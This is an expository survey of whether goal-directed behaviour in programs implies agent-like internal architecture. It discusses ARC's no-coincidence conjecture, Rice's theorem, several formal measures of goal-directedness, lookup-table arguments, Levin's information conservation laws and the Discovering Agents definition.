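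An advice string can make P plausible without proving it. For example, the advice might be "the first n bits don't change", for a circuit that leaves those bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. In terms of the last 2n bits, the expected number of exceptions is only about one, so such a circuit has P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept every circuit of this kind that has P. Since nothing visible distinguishes these from the ones without P, it will presumably accept many of those too.

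If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Every circuit that never outputs 1 would then have a short proof of this that we can check quickly. Given any circuit C with n input bits, we can build a reversible circuit that receives three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It outputs them unchanged if C outputs 1 on x, and flips every bit of z otherwise. An exception to P then requires an x on which C outputs 1, so the new circuit has P if and only if C never outputs 1. Allowing the verifier to make mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP.

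### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation. A refutation would be a major result in itself. If NP equalled coNP, a checker of short proofs would serve as the verifier, so refuting the conjecture would prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. (This assumes that property P is rare among random circuits, as nearly everyone expects. Hilton writes that the center would have to abandon the conjecture if it weren't.)

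*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) examines how much the 99% figure matters. Under an extra assumption about how circuit problems translate into one another, a verifier that wrongly accepts at most 1% of the circuits without P can be turned into one that wrongly accepts as small a share as we like. The new verifier checks the circuit, then translates it into another circuit and checks that too. Its running time may grow exponentially as the permitted share shrinks, so the argument doesn't extend to zero errors or prove that NP = coNP. The post leans towards the view that the conjecture is false.

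There is a little evidence on the other side. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, generated by a method a commenter had proposed, the structure responsible for P was obvious at a glance. But small circuits have little room for hidden structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

The center has since concentrated on a related idea, the *matching sampling principle*. According to *Competing with sampling*, for any kind of neural network there should be an algorithm that, given an explanation about as long as the network's list of parameters, estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The estimate must be "mechanistic", a term the center has not defined formally. Roughly, the algorithm may not assume that inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. If it gets the output 1 on a hundred inputs and has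 no structural reason to expect more 1s, it should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give an estimate of 1.

The principle would also cover arbitrary Turing machines if we stop them after a million steps. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reported an algorithm that beats sampling on average for certain networks with random weights, but such networks have little structure to explain. Finding structure and turning it into advice is harder, and the center concedes in the same post that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case.

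A former researcher at the center argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack" in a model's training text, have no deeper explanation. In a 2026 reply, the center accepts this for facts about the outside world but holds that everything a purely computational system does should have an explanation. That claim makes the agenda more ambitious and easier to refute.

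### What the conjecture would mean for agents

*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* describes the underlying hope in a form close to Garrabrant's: if a circuit's function has a surprising property, the circuit's code will, with high probability, have some simple property that accounts for it. Solving every maze is surprising because a random program has almost no chance of doing it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the circuits are finite, the verifier may make mistakes, and somebody else supplies the explanation.

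But the explanation could describe almost any structure. For the searcher, it might be the argument that the numbers on the squares are distances to the exit. For the matrix program, it would be a fact about powers of A. A lookup table may be so large that listing and checking every entry is a short explanation relative to its size. All three programs could satisfy the conjecture without sharing anything that could reasonably be called an "agent-like architecture". The conjecture also concerns only the property P. Extending it to goal-directed behaviour would require formally defining that behaviour and estimating how unlikely it is.

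There may also be an explanation that nobody can find. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* points to cryptography, where a circuit can behave surprisingly for a reason that only the holder of a secret key can recognise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats deliberately obfuscated networks as hopeless to analyse from their finished weights alone, and proposes recording structure as training creates it.

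Finally, the conjecture doesn't guarantee that a circuit with an acceptable explanation has the surprising property P. Suppose one random circuit in a trillion has P and the verifier accepts 1% of random circuits, as the conjecture allows. Only one in ten billion of the accepted circuits then has P. Garrabrant's equivalence requires implications from behaviour to structure and from structure to behaviour, but the conjecture provides only the first.

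## Do probabilistic definitions of agency avoid the problem?

The no-coincidence conjecture could apply to agents only if somebody first defined goal-directed behaviour. A *utility function* gives a number to every possible course of events. The obvious definition, that a policy is goal-directed if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, doesn't work because almost any policy meets it. For any policy that never acts at random, we can give a course of events a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. The policy then always gets the maximum utility, so by this definition even a program that prints "none" for every maze is goal-directed.

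Policies that act at random also qualify, because all policies are equally good if every course of events has a utility of 0. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation to 1998 work on inferring goals from behaviour.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) examines a richer scheme, in which an observer attributes both a goal and beliefs to a system. The goal is that some event happens at least once. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour would make the event as likely as possible in a world that matched the beliefs. The paper proves that every system has a permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. Every deterministic system also has one that no other behaviour fits. (A system that tosses coins doesn't, because if choosing at random between left and right is optimal, always going left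 is just as good.) The program that prints "none" is deterministic, so requiring a unique fit doesn't separate agents from other systems either.

We could also require the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as the system learns more, but this helps only if we judge the system solely against others with the same limited memory. McGregor and colleagues show that if we update the beliefs by Bayes' rule and assume that the event hasn't happened yet, the new attribution is also permissible. The assumption is harmless because nothing the system does after the event affects the goal.

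Every program that always produces an action maximises some utility function, so the property is trivial among such programs. A useful definition has to exclude some behaviours, and then Rice's theorem applies again.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed asking how useful it is to describe a system as pursuing a goal. We can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics, from what its parts are designed for, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett called the third method the *intentional stance*. For him, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well this way, whatever happens inside it.

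*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go well, it is far easier to state the goal of winning than to list the network's weights, even if the network only reacts to the current position and never looks ahead.

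The alignment researcher Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness depends only on a system's complete behaviour, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. If two systems always behave alike, they are equally goal-directed, even if one is a huge lookup table and the other contains a little person who makes the decisions. Shimi reasoned that people ask how goal-directed an AI system is in order to predict whether it will be safe and competitive, both of which depend on its behaviour. Nobody can observe complete behaviour, so in practice we have to look inside the system, but what we find there is only evidence of how it would behave. On this view, goal-directedness is a semantic property that we estimate from the code.

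Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied with a comparison to anger. Knowing that people are angry helps us predict whether they will throw a punch, but two equally angry people may act differently, and a purely behavioural definition would struggle with people who only pretend to be angry. Ngo thinks we can describe goal-directedness in terms of cognition or behaviour, and that both descriptions are equally legitimate. Ngo gave the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that searches through possible continuations. One of its networks plays very well even without the search. It would be hard to tell the two apart by watching them play, but knowing which one is playing helps to predict its moves in new positions.

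The AlphaGo example doesn't refute Shimi, because if the two systems would play differently in some positions, their complete behaviours differ. Shimi conceded that the argument from safety and competitiveness probably fails, since other things also affect safety and competitiveness, but still held that systems with identical behaviour are equally goal-directed. Ngo thought cases of identical behaviour were too remote to shape our concepts, because two generally intelligent systems could hardly behave identically in every situation without doing basically the same thinking, unless one was an infinite lookup table.

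Such pairs are easy to find on simple tasks. For example, the searcher and the matrix program are both short and agree on every maze. Ngo may still be right about more general systems, but that would need a proof. Shimi's later post, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, offers ways to summarise a system's complete behaviour but explicitly does not propose them as a definition.

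### Agent or device?

We can use probabilities to make "useful for prediction" precise. Suppose a program makes ten moves on a grid, and each takes it closer to the exit. An agent that heads for the exit but sometimes makes mistakes might move closer with probability 0.9 each time, so it would make all ten moves with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If only one of the four directions leads closer each time, a device that picks directions at random would make them with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The moves are therefore about 366,000 times as likely if the program is the agent as if it is the random device. If we thought both hypotheses equally likely beforehand, we should now be 99.9997% sure that the program is an agent.

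But suppose the exit lies due north, and we also consider the device "always go north". It makes these ten moves with probability 1, almost three times the agent's probability of making them. Even if we give this device only a tenth of the total weight of all devices, the ratio in favour of agents drops from 366,000 to 3.5.

A winding route would be better evidence. There are 4¹⁰ possible lists of ten moves, about a million, and for each list there is a device that follows it blindly. If we give all these devices equal weight, together they predict the route no better than the random device does, because only one of them has the right list. The verdict therefore depends on how much more weight we give to simple devices than to complicated ones.

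Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. Let M_d be the probability of the system's actions, given its observations, averaged over all the devices we consider and weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Let M_g be the same average over agents. Each agent has a utility function, takes a best action for it with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise takes some other action. If agents and devices start out equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives

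P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The devices could respond only to their last move and to what was directly in front of them, which still allows about 280 trillion sets of fixed responses. The table gives −ln M_d and −ln M_g for several paths. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

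| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path is about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The wall-following path looks like the behaviour of a device, although a similar rule, "stay against the left wall", reaches the exit of every maze that has no loops. So a system can be very good at a task and still count as a device.

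The verdict also depends on which agents we consider. On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. This path scored 64.49 as a device and 92.14 as an agent with a fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.30, which changed the verdict from device to agent.

Considering more devices can also change the result. Suppose we include every computable device and halve a device's weight for each extra bit in its description. Some of these devices work out what an agent with a given goal would do, and then do it. Describing such a device takes only a fixed number of bits, c, more than describing the goal. M_d is then at least M_g/2ᶜ, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2ᶜ, however long we watch.

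Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices that take a long time to compute. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the computation needed to plan, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose reducing the weight of agents.

"Agent" here means that a goal is a good description of the program's actions. The Go network that never looks ahead may well qualify, so a 99.9% posterior that a program is an agent is not a 99.9% probability that it searches or has a world model. Orseau and colleagues assign weights to descriptions of behaviour. To answer Garrabrant's probabilistic question about architecture, we would have to assign weights to programs according to how they work inside.

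### How rarely do other policies do as well?

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents, deals with contrived goals by charging for their complexity. One version of the measure, in *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, draws policies at random, with shorter programs more likely, and asks how rarely they do as well as a given policy π. Its score is the highest value of

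log₂(1/p) − K(U, B)

over all computable utility functions U and all beliefs B about the environment that the theory allows. Here p is the probability that a randomly drawn policy achieves at least as much expected utility as π, according to those beliefs. K(U, B) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U and B together, in bits.

Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe a goal and some beliefs, and one random policy in 2⁸⁰ does as well as π. This interpretation of π then scores 80 − 50 = 30 bits. If U rewards whatever π does, p may be tiny, but we can't describe U without describing π, so the two terms roughly cancel and the score is about zero. The program that prints "none" also scores about zero, because it is so short that random draws often match it.

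Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces log₂(1/p) with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π. Whether the two versions always agree up to a constant is an open problem.

Under both definitions, apart from a constant, no policy can score more than the length of the shortest program that computes it. The searcher is short, so oddly, its score must be low. A commenter raised the problem more generally. An explicit optimiser can consist of a description of its goal and a general search procedure, so it need not be much longer than that description. It may therefore get a low score even though it pursues the goal extremely well.

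Kosoy knew this, regards the measure as a toy model, and expects a realistic version to account for computing time. A policy could then score well if finding a good action takes much more work than recognising one. The searcher might still score low, because finding a path through a maze is not much harder than checking one.

Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from rescaling. This would have been a strong answer to the problem that every behaviour fits many utility functions. But another commenter suggested that changing the utility function far from the optimal policy's path might not change which policy is optimal, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. For example, if the agent never takes a certain action, we can set the utility of everything that would follow it to 0, and the same policy remains optimal. Kosoy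 has suggested ways to repair the conjecture.

### How well does a goal predict the actions?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) stay closer to Dennett. They call a system goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the function helps to predict the system's actions. A utility function alone can't be used to predict actions, because systems can pursue the same goal with more or less skill. So for each level of expected utility that a system could achieve, they use the most random policy that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill.

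Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, uses whichever of these policies, π′, best predicts the system's actual policy π. If the system chooses among k actions, one decision contributes

E[ln π′(action | observation)] − ln(1/k),

where E is the average over what π actually does. The second term is the score of someone who guesses at random. For several decisions, we add the contributions and choose the π′ with the highest total.

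"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each with probability 0.5. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best π′ does the same, and its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG, because its moves are equally predictable from the cheese's position.

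In the ten-move example, with utility equal to the number of moves towards the exit, a program that makes the right move 90% of the time scores about 0.95 per move, or 9.5 in total. If the exit is always due north, a program that always goes north scores the maximum of 13.9, because MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, not with other devices.

Moving the target solves this. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes left finds it half the time. Knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict what the mouse will do, so the mouse's score is 0.

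The experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* used a four-by-ten grid with the goal in the top right corner and a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blew the system towards the cliff. One experiment tested policies that made between 10% and 90% of their moves at random. As the randomness increased, MEG towards the actual reward fell from 2.4 to almost 0. Over the same range, the score fell from 26.1 to about 0.1 when the algorithm could choose its own utility function over squares. Even for the least random policy, some other utility function predicted the moves far better than the actual reward did.

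In another experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal covered between one and four squares. MEG towards the actual reward was 37.8 for one square, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the overall fall to the fact that more policies do well at an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. They don't explain the small rise at four squares. With an unknown utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

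The measure depends heavily on which variables a utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with the program whose goal is to print "none". MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. They hope eventually to use utility functions that refer to a neural network's internal states, in which case the score would no longer be a semantic property.

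### What remains undecidable

As they stand, all three measures depend only on behaviour, so scoring above a given threshold is a semantic property. For any sensible threshold this property is nontrivial, so no algorithm can decide it for arbitrary code. For example, suppose a version of the program T runs M on w and then goes straight to a balloon. Orseau and colleagues' formula gives this program a high probability of being an agent if and only if M halts on w.

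We can confirm that the probability is high by running the program. But a table that stores the same moves also has a high probability, just as it would share other semi-decidable properties.

If the program must make each move within a time limit and we use simple classes of agents and devices like those in the experiments, we can compute its score on a particular grid. If we include all computable devices, nobody can calculate M_d exactly, even with a complete record of the moves. We can only approach it from below by running more candidate programs for longer.

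Kosoy's measure has a similar problem. To find the shortest description of a utility function, we would have to know whether shorter programs that are still running will ever produce it. A time limit on the policy doesn't help.

MEG is easier to compute. In a model with finitely many states and steps, a policy is a finite table of probabilities. If we know the utility function, we only have to adjust the assumed level of skill. As this level varies, any local maximum of predictive accuracy is also the global maximum, so an algorithm can approach the best value step by step.

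When a neural network represents an unknown utility function, the algorithm may stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound. This probably explains why the unknown-utility score averaged 34.3 in the experiment with a one-square goal, below the 37.8 for the actual reward. A search over all utility functions should have scored at least as high as the actual reward.

Even in a finite model, we need a gap between the scores we accept and those we reject, just as we do for failure rates in random tests. A definition that requires a high score on mazes of every size is undecidable even under a time limit, because the program U keeps its high score if and only if M never halts.

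### Does agency depend on the observer?

Anyone using one of these measures has to choose which devices to consider, which language to measure complexity in, or which variables a goal may involve. Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

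What the lookup table does depends on where we draw the boundary between the program and its surroundings. It solves small mazes if we count the stored answers as part of the program, but if we count them as part of the surroundings, the program only fetches whatever is stored at a given address. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a policy that maps each state to an action is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if we think of it as one fixed function.

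Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples target MEG. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, moving at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, moving at random is again optimal.

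These two cases are not a serious problem for MEG, because it is 0 when all policies have the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true, but only in the sense that no behaviour provides any evidence of the goal.

Their point about the precision of goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could move or replace the cheese to find out, but there are always more distinctions than we can test. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, even seeking the cheese and seeking the corner looked the same throughout training.

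Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse, so that each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The calculation then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits what anyone can compute in practice, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the observer.

One reply to both papers is that a quantity can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. An object's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we agree on that, we all get the same number. The analogy is imperfect, because physicists know how to convert speeds from one frame to another, and nobody has given such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues mention that we might follow Dennett and choose the frame that predicts or explains best. McGregor and colleagues regard the intentional stance as optional, so they expect an observer to be able to apply it in more than one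 way and don't see this as a defect.

Under Kosoy's measure, the choice of programming language used to measure complexity seems to matter less for strong agents. Changing the language changes the score by at most a constant, so a policy that scores far above that constant counts as highly agentic in both languages. For a rock, or something as simple as the searcher, the constant may be larger than the score. The measure also takes a system's inputs and outputs as given, so it doesn't address the choice of boundary.

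Garrabrant's question is about programs. We normally specify a program's inputs and outputs in advance, so the boundary is less of a problem than it is for a mouse or a thermostat. We still have to choose what counts as a goal and how well a goal must predict the program's actions. Two observers who choose differently may disagree about the same program because they are asking about different semantic properties. Rice's theorem applies to each of these properties unless the property is trivial.

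## Do definitions that include a program's causal history avoid the problem?

Garrabrant's second suggestion takes into account how a program came about, which neither its behaviour nor its code determines. Two copies of the maze table can match character for character even though one came from running the searcher and the other from lucky guesses. A definition that includes causal history can classify them differently.

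### The longer conjecture

The longer form of Garrabrant's conjecture is that if you see a program with agent-like behaviour, some agent-like architecture must exist in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to your attention.

The definition includes causal history because of giant lookup tables. The maze table contains no searcher, but perhaps nobody can produce such a table without running something like a searcher, in which case the table isn't a counterexample.

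The part about attention deals with a program that prints every possible table. If each table has 100 rows and each row holds one of four moves, there are 4¹⁰⁰ tables, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A few lines of code can print them all, including the one that is right in every row, and whoever wrote the code needn't have known anything about the task. But the printout is useless until somebody picks out the right table, and that may take an agent. Picking it out also takes as much information as writing it from scratch, since a number between 1 and 4¹⁰⁰ takes 200 bits to specify, as does a list of 100 moves at two bits each.

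The Sphex wasp is a harder case. In the well-known story, the wasp drags its prey to the entrance of its burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the prey. If an experimenter moves the prey a little during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and will repeat this endlessly. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the observation to Henri Fabre in 1879 and calls the story an old and questionable anecdote, because the results are less clear than its message. For the conjecture, it only matters that some animals have useful routines they didn't work out for themselves.

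A commenter asked Garrabrant whether such a wasp is not an agent at all or is part of a larger agent that did its searching where the wasp's ancestors lived. Garrabrant wanted a definition of agent-like architecture broad enough to include evolution, but thought there might be degrees of agency. Perhaps evolution can't get much beyond Sphex-like behaviour unless it first produces an animal that does some searching of its own.

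### Older arguments about lookup tables

Philosophers had already asked whether a lookup table or its programmers should get the credit for its behaviour. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A large team of programmers first lists every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one side's contributions all make sense. Each time the person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random, and types the next sentence in it. Its replies are therefore sensible whatever the person types. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.

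One could object that this is true of any machine people build. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whereas every pun the conversation machine makes is one that a programmer thought of. Block argued that we need a "partly etiological" notion of intelligent behaviour to draw this distinction, one that takes into account where the behaviour comes from. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

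The closest forerunner of Garrabrant's conjecture is *GAZP vs. GLUT* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which is about consciousness. "GLUT" stands for "giant lookup table". A table for conversations of twenty ten-word remarks, with a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. Yudkowsky considers a table that reproduces a particular human brain's behaviour, and asks how anything so improbable came to exist. If somebody computed it from a description of the brain, its output mentions consciousness for the same reason that speech from a mobile phone does, which is that there is a conscious person at the other end.

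Suppose instead that a factory makes all possible tables and somebody picks out the right one. Yudkowsky then locates the consciousness in whatever identified that table. If a philosopher stipulates that the right table came out by chance, Yudkowsky says the source is the philosopher, who had to know what a human would say in order to specify the table. He accepts that a table that really did come out by chance wouldn't be conscious.

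Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning "Follow-The-Improbability". Like Garrabrant's conjecture, it leads back to the table's history and the process that selected the table. But it is an argument by example, and Garrabrant wanted something closer to a proof.

### Where 200 bits can come from

In a hypothetical building with 100 junctions, exactly one of four corridors at each junction leads to the exit, and the builders drew lots to decide which. A robot chooses its corridors using a table with one row per junction. If we fill in the rows at random, the probability that all of them are right is 0.25¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

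We need to explain why the table matches a building whose layout didn't depend on it. The improbability of the particular table doesn't need explaining, because every other table is just as improbable. One commenter on Garrabrant's question therefore counted behaviour as agent-like only if it brings about a consequence that somebody could have specified in advance. Otherwise we could observe what any system does and call that its target.

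Weak performance needs much less explanation. The probability that a random table is right at 50 or more of the 100 junctions is about one in 15 million, or 24 bits. An ordinary computer generating random tables will soon find one. So any theorem of this kind has to require a level of performance high enough to rule out luck.

Leonid Levin made the idea that such information has to come from somewhere exact in 1974. Let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x in bits. The *algorithmic mutual information* of x and y is

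I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

the number of bits we save by describing x and y together instead of separately. Let y be the list of right corridors. Because the builders drew lots, y almost certainly has no description much shorter than 200 bits. A table that is right throughout is the same list, so it shares about 200 bits with y. A randomly filled table typically shares almost none.

Levin stated two conservation laws. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, gives them in the following form for finite strings. For any algorithm A that produces an output from x,

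I(A(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c,

where c depends on A but not on x or y. Computing therefore can't create more than a fixed amount of information about y. For random processes, let z be a string drawn at random by a procedure that may depend on x. Then the average of 2 to the power I((x, z) : y) is at most 2 to the power I(x : y) + c. It follows that the probability of gaining k bits or more, beyond the constant, is at most 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 200 this is 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, the same number as before.

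The constant c matters because an algorithm can have the answers written into it. A program that prints the right table from an empty input adds 200 bits, but those bits were already in its code. For infinite sequences, Vereshchagin shows that c is at most the length of A's shortest description plus a fixed number, so a short algorithm can't add much.

These theorems cover algorithms and computable random processes. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin argues that they hold for everything that can physically happen, so no process can create significant information about a specific mathematical sequence. Levin calls this the Independence Postulate and presents it as an extended form of the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that algorithms can compute anything that can be computed. The postulate is an assumption about the world, so nobody can prove it mathematically.

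The conservation laws fit the building much better than the original maze task. The right answers to mazes follow from the rules, and a short program can print all of them by running the searcher on one maze after another. The Kolmogorov complexity of the five-billion-entry table is therefore at most the length of that program, perhaps a few thousand bits, and the table can't share more information than this with anything. Producing the table took billions of searches, but the conservation laws don't account for computing time. Garrabrant wrote of *logical* mutual information, presumably to cover facts that follow from known rules but take work to find out, though nobody in that discussion defined the term.

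### Does shared information imply a common cause?

Garrabrant hoped for a theorem similar to the claim that correlation does imply causation. Statisticians have such a principle, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two quantities are statistically dependent, one causes the other or they have a common cause. But applying it requires many observations, and we may have only one table and one building.

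*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) extends the principle to single objects. If I(x : y) is significantly greater than zero, x and y have "some kind of common past", meaning that one influenced the other or something else influenced both. For example, when two texts share long passages, we conclude that one author copied from the other or that both copied from a third.

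Janzing and Schölkopf derive this from a model of causation in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an extra input, and the extra inputs share no information with one another. Under this model, two objects without a common past can share at most a constant number of bits. We can reject the conclusion by rejecting the model, but then we have to accept unexplained coincidences.

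A long match between two strings isn't always evidence that the people who wrote them communicated. Suppose two people each write down the first 1,000 binary digits of π. A short program prints these digits, so the two strings share little information, and both people could easily have thought of them. Similarly, two programmers who produce identical maze tables may each have written a searcher independently.

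The verdict also depends on what we already know. Any two people share much of their genomes because both are human, so to find out whether they are related, we have to measure what their genomes share beyond what is common to all humans. Likewise, two correct tables for the building share 200 bits because both match the building, so the shared bits don't show that anybody copied one table from the other. If both tables contained the same ten mistakes, that would suggest copying.

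A practical problem is that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss computable substitutes, but these can miss a connection. For example, an encrypted copy of a text shares nearly all its information with the original and the key together, but if the encryption is as strong as cryptographers believe, nobody without the key can detect the connection with an efficient test.

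### Histories without a planner

We can infer that the table and the building have a common past, but not that this past contained a planner. Suppose the table came from pure chance, a planner, or some kind of blind selection, and that before looking at it we gave chance a probability of 99.9% and the other two 0.05% each. If planners and selection both reliably produce correct tables, finding that the table is correct lowers the probability of chance to about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁸. Planning and selection rise to 50% each, so they are as likely relative to each other as before.

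Blind selection can easily produce a correct table. It starts with a random table, which will have about 75 wrong rows. Each trial puts a random move in a random row, tests the new table in the building, and keeps the change unless the number of correct rows has gone down. If k rows are wrong, the next trial corrects one of them with probability k/400, so the expected number of trials is 400 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/75), or about 1,960. Filling in whole tables at random would take about 10⁶⁰ trials.

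This doesn't violate Levin's laws, because the information comes from the building. Each decision to keep or discard a change conveys at most one bit, so about 2,000 trials are more than enough for 200 bits. The process has no map of the building and never predicts the effect of a change. We could call it a search, because it tries out candidates and keeps the better ones, but it searches by acting, whereas Garrabrant's candidate architecture searches using a world model.

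The information can also come from simple copying. Somebody could build a flat model of the building with its only drain at the exit, and let rain fall on it. At every junction the water flows out through the corridor that leads to the exit, so a camera can record the whole table. The person who set this up may well be an agent, but that person didn't work out the 200 bits.

A commenter in the discussion of the agent structure problem described a computer that sends out simple robots, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and sends out more like them the next day. This arrangement has no obvious world model or planner. The computer is then upgraded so that it learns from video to predict how well a design will do, and searches for designs it predicts will do well. Now it has both a world model and a search, although the upgrade only made the same process faster. The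 final robots could be identical with or without the upgrade.

We could define "world model" and "search" broadly enough to cover all of these cases. If a world model is anything that has mutual information with the environment, and search is any process that provides information about outcomes, then reliable success does require both, as another commenter pointed out to Garrabrant. The wasp's ancestral habitats then count as its world model, and the model building in the rain counts as a searcher. Garrabrant asked whether this argument could be made to feel more like a formal proof. It probably could with Levin's inequalities, but the theorem would only show that the information came from somewhere.

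### Would the program have been different?

A stricter condition requires the history to respond to consequences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

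Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Left becomes the better choice if we either usually put the cheese on the left or make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. If the mouse switches to left once it has had enough trials to notice the change, it is adapting to the effects of its actions.

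Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They change how one part of the world works, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes. Two further checks show what the mouse is after:

- If finding the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position was therefore only a means to an end.
- If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, the mouse stops adapting to the location of the cheese too. It was therefore adapting for the sake of the consequences.

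This second check excludes the camera that records rainwater. Moving the exit and its drain changes the recorded table, but the table would change even if nobody were ever going to use it, so the camera isn't responding to what the table does. The blind selection process passes the check because it responds only to test results. If the table had no effect on where the robot went, the results would never vary, and the process would wander at random regardless of where the exit was. So this definition separates planning and selection from copying and luck, but not from each other.

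A thermostat on its own fails the test. If somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have built a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They likewise count the trial-and-error training of a neural network as an agent, but generally not the finished network, which no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

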